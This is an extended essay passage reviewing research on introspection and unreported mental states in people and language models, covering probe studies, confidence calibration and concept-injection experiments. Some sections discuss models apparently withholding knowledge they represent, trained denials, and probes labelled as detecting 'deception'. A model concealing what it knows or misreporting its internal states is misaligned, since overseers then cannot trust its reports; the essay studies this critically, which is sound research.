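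One test is whether someone else could guess a person's state as well as the person can report it. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, asked people to predict their scores on five Implicit Association Tests about gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of the patterns, but people's own predictions were significantly better than those of randomly chosen other participants and those based on the typical pattern. Morris and Kurdi (2023) likewise found that people predict their own scores much better than observers who know only their demographic details. But explicit attitudes, the ones people readily state, explained more of the variation in the predictions than implicit attitudes did.

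So people know something about themselves that helps them predict their scores, but it might just be their explicit attitudes. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* tried to rule this out with eight experiments on 6,794 people. The researchers created new attitudes so that the explicit and implicit ones shifted in opposite directions. If people could introspect their implicit attitudes, their predictions should have followed those. On average, the predictions followed the explicit attitudes instead.

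Individual differences also suggest that people inferred their implicit attitudes. The association between people's predictions and their implicit attitudes was 0.38 among those whose explicit and implicit attitudes agreed, but only 0.11 among those whose attitudes diverged. The remaining 0.11 could reflect a little introspection, and attitudes formed during an experiment might be harder to notice than ones people have had for years. Still, most of the accuracy in these experiments seems to come from inference.

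It is less clear whether a report based on inference shows that the attitude is accessible. According to *A Patchier Picture Still*, the philosopher Jules Holroyd thinks that people know their implicit attitudes only by inferring them from their observed behaviour. The article suggests in reply that Hahn's participants predicted their scores before they had any behaviour on the tests to observe. But people can extrapolate from past behaviour, so predicting a result in advance doesn't require introspection.

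A participant who correctly predicts a biased score has attributed an attitude to themselves. They may know about the attitude without endorsing it, like Moran's patient, who accepts her analyst's interpretation. A language model might also correctly attribute a state to itself from what it has read about language models, even if the state has no effect on its report.

### What counts as a fair question

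Some psychologists have tried to set general criteria for when a failure to report something is good evidence that a person is unaware of it. In *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994), Shanks and St John reviewed experiments in which people seemed to learn things without knowing it. In a typical one, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They do better than chance but can't state the rules.

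Shanks and St John argued that researchers testing awareness must ask about the information that drives the behaviour. Participants may be relying on memories of short fragments, such as two letters that often appeared together, rather than on the rules. If so, they never learned the rules they are asked to report, though they might well be able to report the fragments.

The same problem affects an experiment on self-deception by Quattrone and Tversky (1984). Participants held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it. The researchers then told some of them that tolerating the cold for longer indicated a healthy heart, told others the opposite, and repeated the test. Many participants' times shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to change them. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them unconsciously believed that they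 had tried. Mele points out that the shift can be explained without that belief. Participants only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a change would be a good sign, which they could presumably have reported. In the voice experiments, too, the skin may have been responding to familiarity, in which case "Do you know this voice?" would have been a better question than "Is this your voice?"

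Shanks and St John also required that the question be sensitive enough to pick up everything the person consciously knows. Someone who can't describe a rule may still be able to choose the right string from a pair, or say that one of them feels more familiar. In the Chicago case, the probe produces a number between 0 and 1, while the user gets a single word. It would be fairer to ask the model for a percentage. The probe also has an advantage because researchers fit it to many labelled examples, while the model answers without practice.

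In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks kept these two requirements and added that the question must be immediate and reliable. An *immediate* question comes during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget what they were thinking and make up plausible reasons. A language model doesn't forget in the same way, since it can still draw on the activations from earlier text in its context. But later text can change what it represents about Chicago, so it's best to ask straight away and take a new probe reading at the same time.

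Newell and Shanks call a question *reliable* if its answers aren't affected by things that don't affect the behaviour itself, such as a wish to please the experimenter. People who are ashamed of a bias may deny it while their reaction times stay the same. Training that rewarded a model for certain denials could have a similar effect, and a researcher might then mistake a state the model was trained to deny for one it cannot report.

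These requirements guard against calling a state inaccessible too soon, but not against mistaking a lucky guess or a good inference for access. That is why the IAT researchers had to compare people's predictions with those of others and separate explicit from implicit attitudes.

### How much a missing report shows

A person or model may fail to report a state that they can report, even when the question is fair. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a state is reportable, and assumes that reportable states are reported on 20% of trials and inaccessible states never are. The 20% is roughly how often a strong language model noticed concepts that researchers had planted in its activations.

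In a hypothetical set of 200 states, 100 are inaccessible and 100 are reportable. After one question, all 100 inaccessible states remain unreported, and so do 80 of the reportable ones. The probability that an unreported state is inaccessible is therefore 100/180, or about 56%, only slightly higher than the 50% before the question.

If *r* is the report rate and the trials are independent, the probability of inaccessibility after *n* silences is

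P(inaccessible) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)^*n*).

With a report rate of 20%, ten silences raise the probability to about 90%. With a report rate of 60%, one silence raises it to about 71%, and three raise it to 94%. Three silences after a sensitive question are therefore better evidence than ten after a less sensitive one.

A starting probability of 50% may be too high. If only one state in 20 is inaccessible, silence at the 60% report rate raises the probability of inaccessibility from 5% to just 12%. The calculation also assumes that nobody reports a state by accident. If a model reports doubts on 20% of trials whether or not it has any, its silence is not evidence that it has doubts it cannot report.

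The most doubtful assumption is that the trials are independent. A report rate of 20% could mean that every reportable state has a one-in-five chance of being reported on each trial. It could also mean that a fifth of reportable states are reported every time and the rest are never reported in response to that particular question. Ten silences are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 56%. If instead two fifths of reportable states are reported half the time and the rest never are, the average is still 20%, but ten silences raise the probability to only about 62%.

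Repeated trials on the same state are usually not independent. A person who misunderstands a question or is embarrassed by it will probably react the same way the next time. When a researcher runs the same prompt through a model ten times, the activations for the prompt are essentially the same each time, and only the random choice of words in the reply differs. This is why the 1,000 attempts at each question in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues couldn't establish that the answers were inaccessible. Varying the wording, the form of the answer and the surrounding conversation makes the trials more independent, though a habit of denial acquired in training could still affect all of them.

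The best way to estimate the report rate is with a *positive control*, a state that the person or model is known to be able to report, tested with the same question. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether a report is missing because the state is inaccessible or because the question is bad. In the Chicago case, the researcher could collect other wrong answers that the model is known to correct when challenged, and follow each with "How confident are you in that answer?" If the model usually expresses doubt about those answers but never about Chicago, that is evidence that it can't report any doubt it has about Chicago. If it rarely expresses doubt about any of them, the question is a poor test of what the model can report.

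The control also has to be about as hard to report as the state in question. If the model reports the control states 60% of the time but would report a state like the Chicago one only 20% of the time, the researcher will think that one silence has raised the probability of inaccessibility to 71%, when it has only reached 56%. Matching the two is difficult because nobody knows in advance how hard the Chicago state would be to report. Researchers can start by choosing control states that produce similar probe outputs, but a probe can easily detect a state that the model makes little use of.

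## Studies that compare probes with what models say

Researchers have often found that a probe run on a model's activations while it answers a question indicates a different answer from the one the model gives. This mismatch can have mundane causes, although some researchers have concluded that the model knew the truth and said something else.

### Disagreements about ordinary facts

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to classify these disagreements. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small by today's standards, on three sets of two-answer questions. They compared the probability that the model gave each answer with the output of a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their opening example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer favours "yes" and the probe favours "no".

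The probes were more accurate on all three sets. For GPT-J, the lead was 0.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, 4.5 points on science exam questions, and 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

A probe can have a lead like this without detecting hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that much of the lead came from better *calibration*, which means that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on 100 hard questions, but "yes" is correct for only 45 of them. A calibrated probe would give "yes" a probability of 45% and choose "no" every time. It would get 55 right, ten more than the model, even though it never gives any answer a probability above 55%.

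In other cases, the probe and the model were good at different questions. On the web and science questions, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Averaging the two raised accuracy on the science questions from 88.6% for the probe alone to 90.5%. If the probe had been detecting a truth that the answers merely concealed, adding the answers should have helped very little.

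Liu and colleagues use "deception", in quotation marks, for cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. These cases look the most like hidden knowledge, but they were common only on CREAK, where GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance. Liu and colleagues used a single wording for each set of questions and thought that better wordings would probably change the results, especially on CREAK, so the wording used there may have been the worst.

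The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on the web questions.

### Denials of sentience

It may be possible to check whether a model believes what it says about its own sentience, even though nobody knows how to check whether it is sentient. Kaiser and Enderby wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that there is something it is like to be you?", and more than a hundred others about emotions and the senses. They asked each question about the model itself, about language models in general and about humans, and they also asked a version of each with "not" added.

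They used three kinds of probe: the logistic probe, a mass-mean probe, and TTPD. The mass-mean probe uses only the direction from the average "no" question to the average "yes" question. TTPD uses two directions, one for truth and one for whether the question contains a negation. They trained all three on questions with known answers, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?", including the copies in which an instruction forced the model to say yes or no.

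The table gives the average probability of "yes" on the general questions, first from the model's answer and then from the logistic probe. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | About humans | About language models | About itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.06 |

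The models answer that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the logistic probe's outputs match these answers. For Qwen, the result hardly changed (0.06 instead of 0.07) when Kaiser and Enderby trained the probe on general knowledge instead, such as which country a city is in. When they told Qwen always to answer yes, its answers rose to nearly 1, but the logistic probe's output for "you are conscious" stayed below 0.25.

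The other probes were less steady. Under the same instruction, the mass-mean output rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, so it mostly followed the forced answer. Without the instruction, the mass-mean and TTPD probes leaned towards "no" on questions such as "Is it true that you are conscious?" and also on their negations. This might mean that Qwen has no settled view, but it is at least as likely that it misunderstood the questions. When asked whether it was true that it was *not* aware of its own existence, Qwen reasoned that it had no awareness and then answered no.

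A probe can also agree with a model's answer when the model has misread the question. Qwen said that it could hear rhythm in music, and the probe also scored "yes" at 1.00, but Qwen's written reasoning shows that it took "you" to mean the user. The agreement suggests that Qwen meant its answer, though that answer was about the user rather than Qwen itself.

A deeper worry about the denials of sentience is that the probe may track the model's default answer rather than the truth. On ordinary facts, the answer a model gives when nobody interferes is also the true one, so a probe could pass the forced-answer test by learning to predict that default. If companies have trained a model to deny sentience, denial is its default, and such a probe would agree with the denial whatever else the model represented. Kaiser and Enderby needed a positive control, in which training leads a model to deny something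 true and the probe still detects the truth.

### Denials of knowledge

The questions about forbidden knowledge serve as that control, because the logistic probe contradicted Qwen's denials on them. If the probe can contradict a trained denial, its agreement with Qwen's denials of sentience is stronger evidence.

Even if the probe is right, Qwen is probably withholding this knowledge. It is under obvious pressure to deny it, and it sometimes said that language models in general have the knowledge but that it does not, even though the prompt had just identified it as a language model. It could state nearly everything needed to reach the right answer. A simple follow-up would be to ask for the knowledge itself. If a model denies knowing how people fabricate academic papers but can list several methods, then its knowledge of fabrication is accessible, and it is mistaken or pretending only about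 itself.

The mass-mean and TTPD probes didn't contradict these denials, which Kaiser and Enderby regard as further evidence that those probes are less reliable. They have independent reasons to prefer the logistic probe, which was more accurate on held-out questions and less affected by forced answers. But counting the forbidden-knowledge result against the other two probes assumes that Qwen's denials are untruthful, and the test was supposed to find out whether they are.

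The disagreement could also arise if the logistic probe had learned to answer "yes" to any question that sounds illicit. It has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn such an exception from its training questions about drugs and violent crime. A mass-mean probe has a single direction and little room for exceptions. The logistic probe would therefore disagree with the other probes whether it had detected real knowledge or only learned this rule. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with illicit-sounding questions whose true answer is no, such as whether the model knows the combination of the safe at a particular bank. If the probe still gave "yes" a probability near one, it would be responding to the topic.

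### Steering a model away from deception

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) report an experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* that seems to suggest the opposite. They told models to keep focusing on their own focus, then asked about their experience. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reported experiences in every trial with this prompt and in none with other prompts.

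To test whether models are roleplaying when they claim to be conscious, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with features labelled as deception or roleplay. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components that researchers can label. After the self-focus prompt, Llama said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. Suppression also produced more truthful answers than amplification on a test about common misconceptions (44% against 20%). They suggest that models may be roleplaying when they deny experience rather than when they claim it.

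With ordinary prompts, however, Llama never reported experience under either kind of steering. Berg and colleagues use this to argue that the steering doesn't merely switch off a trained disclaimer. But the same result weakens their case about ordinary denials, because if those denials were lies, suppressing deception should have brought out admissions with these prompts too.

Kaiser and Enderby offer another explanation, that the steering changed the model's beliefs instead of making it more honest. They also tried a similar self-focus prompt on Qwen. Qwen's average probability of "yes" to questions about its own sentience rose from 0.05 to 0.31, largely because it now said yes to a few of them, such as whether it can attend to its own mental states. Meanwhile, the logistic probe's output fell from 0.11 to 0.05, which might suggest that the new claims were insincere. But the output was also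 just 0.03 for the negated questions, so the probe favoured "no" both to being conscious and to not being conscious, and it is not a usable guide to what Qwen believes after this prompt.

Berg and colleagues' reading would not make the belief inaccessible either. A model that represents itself as having experience but plays the part of something without it is withholding what it believes.

### Stated confidence

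A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is, so several studies ask for a number and compare it with a probe's output. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the answer would be right.

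They scored both sets of probabilities in two ways. *Expected calibration error* sorts the forecasts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of forecasts in group b and *N* is the total. If 60 forecasts average 90% confidence and 70% of them come true, while another 40 average 50% and half come true, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The other score, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

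The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. The model was right 70% of the time when it gave a probability of 93%, and 44% of the time when it gave 75%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that this overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

The probe's good calibration doesn't show that this model already had a correct estimate and failed to report it. The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, so the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones just as well. They were on the wrong scale, but anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct that without looking at activations, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. The probe had learned its scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes.

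Other models in the same work fit the conclusion better. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked answers clearly better than the stated probabilities (0.783 against 0.691), so the model's activations contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated probabilities. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically clear once Sarfati and colleagues removed the cases where the model had already written its answer in its reasoning. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, the probe ranked answers to maths problems better than the alternatives, but rescaling the stated confidence gave a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

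Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared how a model's activations represent its accuracy and its stated confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often the model gets a question right, using a prompt that asked only for the answer, and another to predict the model's stated confidence, using a prompt that asked only for the confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the *cosine similarity* of the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This measure is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

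Directions at right angles can still carry related information. The axes on a graph of people's heights and weights are at right angles, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Two arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of activations are likely to be nearly at right angles anyway, and these two came from different prompts. When Miao and Ungar instead took the difference between average activations for high and low values, the cosine reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply. The relationship evidently depends on the prompt and on how one measures the direction. It may be fairer to ask a model for its confidence separately from solving the problem.

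The confidence direction does affect what the model says. On maths problems, Miao and Ungar steered along it to move Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then built a system that steers stated confidence to match the accuracy probe's output, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The estimate comes from the researchers' probe, so a well-calibrated statement is not evidence that the model could have produced one by itself.

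*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take stated confidence more seriously, based on the sort of evidence that the standard of use requires. The researchers asked four models multiple-choice questions, had the models rate their confidence in a separate step, and later offered the same questions with an option to abstain. Low ratings predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probabilities the models had given their answers. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%.

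Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's activations just before the answer contained more information than either its stated confidence or its answer probabilities expressed alone. A probe could predict much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer probabilities didn't explain, and much of the variation in answer probabilities that stated confidence didn't explain. So something went unreported here too, but it wasn't knowledge of which answers were right. A probe for correctness at that point had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the model's own answer probabilities.

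### Errors that go unmentioned

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, replaced the answer to an early step with a wrong one, for example by adding one or using the wrong unit, and let the model continue. In every model, a probe told corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of mistake that were not in its training data. Yet none of the four ordinary chat models expressed any doubt in its 258 replies. When told to rate their confidence, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

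The probed state did little of what a belief that there was a mistake should do, even though the result looks like a model noticing a mistake and not reporting it. The probe's output was useless for predicting whether the mistake would spoil the final answer, with scores between 0.47 and 0.53. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged a mistake on 32–39% of problems instead of 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. They claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model relies on it. Judged by how the model uses it, the state is closer to Stich's subdoxastic states than to an unconscious belief. The models may also have been unable to act on the information, since they solved only 23–31% of the clean problems.

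Asking a model to rate its confidence in the final answer is also an indirect way to ask about an earlier step. Shanks and St John would have researchers ask for the same information that the probe detects, which here is whether any earlier step contains a mistake.

Sarfati and colleagues found something similar in their forecasting model. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases. The reasoning had left out an article that mattered, but the model was explaining its forecast, not answering a question about that article's influence. The omission also wasn't general, since the model followed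 an inserted misleading article without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

### What a correctness probe reads

Many of these probes were trained on labels that record whether the model's answer was right. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows how far such a probe's output can drift from the truth. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, trained a probe to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, then asked the model to answer again and applied the same probe. On the 81 questions that the model got wrong both times, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.38, or 0.32 when Tran used probes that had not been trained on those questions. Between the two answers, the model's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.10 across all the questions.

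The probe's output also rose when a user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, so the probe seems to have followed whichever answer the model settled on. The effect held on unseen questions for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Other correctness probes may not behave this way, but researchers have to check whether theirs does before treating its output as what the model really thinks.

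A more general problem is that even an accurate and stable correctness probe can use anything in the activations that tends to accompany mistakes. Similarly, an insurer can predict from a driver's age and car that the driver is likely to crash, without the driver believing that a crash is coming. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the probe gives this answer a 20% chance of being right. The model may represent Canberra as the capital, it may be undecided between several cities, or its activations may only reflect that it often gets this kind of question wrong. The probe's output could be 20% in all three cases, but only the first involves a contrary belief.

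Kaiser and Enderby avoid part of this problem because their labels record the true answer to each question, not whether the model got it right. Their probe can therefore point to a specific answer that contradicts the model's. To show that the model believes that answer, they would still need to rule out that the probe's result reflects a rule about illicit topics, and show that the model uses the information elsewhere.

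The persistent mistakes that Tran reports give little sign of a contrary belief. Starting a new conversation corrected none of the 81, while the model corrected most of them once the user stated the right answer. The model could express doubt, though. When it was allowed to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it did so on 94% of the questions it had twice got wrong and 62% of those it had twice got right. The option evidently made the model more cautious in general, but it also revealed a difference that didn't show in the plain answers.

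Comparing a probe with a model's answer can show that a state is unreported, but not that it is inaccessible, because the model might report it in response to a different question, such as Tran's, which includes an option to abstain. A more accurate probe would measure the state more precisely but still wouldn't show what the model could say about it.

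## Concept-injection experiments

When a model fails to mention something that a probe detects, researchers often can't tell whether the model missed a state or had nothing to report. Concept injection avoids this problem: researchers use steering to plant a known concept, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025.

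### How the experiment works

Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey sends the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He does the same for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtracts their average:

*v*_bread = *a*_bread − (average of *a* over the 100 other words).

The subtraction removes what these requests have in common. In a made-up model with two activations per token, if "bread" gives (3, 1) and the average is (1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0).

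The test is a short conversation. The user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. A scripted "Ok" serves as the model's first reply. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey multiplies the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and adds it at one layer, from the line break before this question to the end of the model's answer. At strength 2, the made-up vector would add (4, 0) to each token's activations. On control trials, he adds nothing.

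Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. A successful answer is coherent, claims that there is an injected thought, and correctly says what the thought is about. The claim must come before the concept word or along with it. If the concept is bread, an answer that opens with "bread" fails, and so does one that denies any injection, starts talking about bread, and only then claims an injected thought.

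These rules reflect what Lindsey means by introspective awareness. A model has it if it can describe some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description is correct.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because developers trained it to say so is accurate, but its statement isn't grounded.
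- *Internality.* The dependence doesn't run through the model's own output. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that bread is on its mind has only read what it wrote.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words. If researchers stimulated neurons that make a model say "love", it might finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything beforehand.

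The experiment tests accuracy and grounding directly, because Lindsey knows which concept he injected and can compare the model's answers with those on control trials. The rule about word order tests internality, at least for the model's claim to have noticed something. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because the vector is still active while the model writes and makes words like "bread" more likely.

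As Lindsey says, the study doesn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. The indirect evidence is that a bread vector obviously tends to make a model say "bread" but has no obvious tendency to make it say "yes". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Morris and Plunkett argue for this reason that detection is the strongest existing test against *causal bypassing*. Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention makes a report accurate without going through the state the report describes.

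### How often models succeed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at strength 2 and at its best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 33%. He also chose the best combination after trying many, which probably inflates the rate a little. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain ten successes when the controls produced no false claims.

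Injection might make the model say yes to everything. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes more often. The vector might also create an impulse to mention the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming a detection might be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the question to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of trials.

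The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also detected random vectors in 9 out of 100 trials, but only when their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8. A random vector has no known meaning, so these detections suggest some sensitivity to disturbances in general.

The other 80% of trials failed in several ways. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at high strengths the concept dominated its answers or its text became incoherent. The model also failed to notice some concepts at strengths where it noticed others. Repeated failure to report one of these concepts is therefore much weaker evidence that it is inaccessible than it would be if the model had an independent 20% chance of reporting it on every trial.

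Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are for models that are now several generations old. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, and he thinks the ability may grow as models improve. But among the other Claude models, success didn't depend strongly on capability.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on open models have given very different results. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reported the same 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tested a model about 50 times larger and found no successes in 400 trials. At low strengths that model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it produced nonsense such as long strings of "caps caps caps". The study used only two concepts and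 a compressed version of the model.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got positive results from the same 405B Llama model. They tested it and a large Qwen model with 821 concepts. Llama's results were best at layer 30, and its detection rate was lowest at layer 70. The failed replication used layers 70 to 100, so it may have used the wrong layers.

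Both models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection on control trials, though Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama 50.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had some access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Their grading method weakens this argument. It counted related guesses as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so the answers marked wrong were unrelated almost by definition. The low identification rate is better evidence against such access, because it was low even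 with this generous grading.

Their other experiments don't depend on wrong guesses:

- They replaced the scripted "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detections about as often as before, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
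- They counted words. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Together, these results suggest that the model notices a disturbance and then guesses what it is, with the active vector sometimes pushing it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

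It is unclear whether Claude also guesses, because the 20% figure covers only answers that both detect and identify the concept. The difference between detecting and identifying is crucial for an avowal-gap account. A model that reports only that something feels odd hasn't attributed any particular belief to itself, so it is much further from avowing one than Moran's patient, who can at least say what she believes.

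Even the claim to have noticed something is open to doubt. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. When Qwen itself had been injected, at many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. At a layer where its answers about itself seemed more trustworthy, it reported feeling that it had hands 29% of the time and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than it reported either of these, so a tendency to go along with strange suggestions explains only part of the effect.

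In an earlier version of the work, the researchers took the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after finding that Qwen also rarely answered yes to questions about itself when the prompt was as long as the one about another model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, test whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. They told Llama 3.1 70B in plain text that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, the model reported injections in these cases too. When they added manipulated text as a third option, the model performed near chance and mostly chose injection. They conclude that such models may detect irregularities in general without inspecting their own states.

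*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers asked three models which of ten positions in a text had received the injection, and all three beat the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers wrote the out-of-place concept word at one of the positions instead of injecting the concept, the models rarely picked that position.

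Lindsey also injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models performed well above chance both at naming the concept when asked what word they were thinking about and at copying the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. They didn't confuse the injected concept with the text, though the vector can easily affect the answer when the question asks for a word.

Not knowing where a state came from matters less than not knowing its content when deciding whether a belief is unconscious. For example, Ellen could admit that she is doing badly in biology without knowing how she found out.

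### Injection and uncertainty

*Introspection or entropy?*, a critique based on 14 open models, proposes that injection mainly raises a model's entropy, meaning that its probabilities become more spread out. A model that was confident of "no" would become less certain and answer "yes" more often. It would then name the concept because the vector is still active.

The critique uses *logits*, the scores a model converts into probabilities. If the model must choose between "yes" and "no", and *d* is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the probability of "yes" is σ(*d*), with the same σ as in a logistic probe. Suppose an injection raises *d* by 4 on every question. If *d* starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model's answers look unchanged. If *d* starts at −3 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability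 rises from 5% to 73%. Lindsey's check with 20 unrelated questions counted answers, so it could have missed a shift like this.

On average across the 14 models, injection shifted the detection question towards "yes" no more than it shifted factual questions, but individual models varied widely. In one small Qwen model the detection question moved 4.14 logits further than the factual ones, while in a larger one it moved 2.83 logits less. The near-zero average therefore doesn't show that none of the models detects anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models the shift towards "yes" was unrelated to sensitivity to the injected concept, but warns that this may not hold for larger ones.

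The critique's clearest result comes from a mismatch test, in which the prompt asks whether there is an injected thought about oceans while the researcher injects either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept should be more likely to answer yes when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection doesn't depend on content, but it doesn't show that the detection is an illusion, because a model that detects only a disturbance would also fail the test.

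If injection only increases uncertainty, it should also make models less sure of a correct "yes". The critique therefore asked models whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control trial. Some models moved towards "no" as predicted and others moved the opposite way, but overall the questions with the most confident answers moved furthest towards uncertainty. Greater uncertainty can't fully explain every model's answers, because it could raise "yes" to 50% at most, and Qwen claimed detections in 53.9% of its coherent answers at its best layer.

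As a commenter pointed out under the critique, *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids the problem of naming. The researchers inject a concept during the first part of a conversation and stop the injection before asking the question. The text is the same with and without the injection, yet under some prompts the model's answers still carry information about which concept was injected. The vector can't be directly producing the word, because it is no longer active when the model answers.

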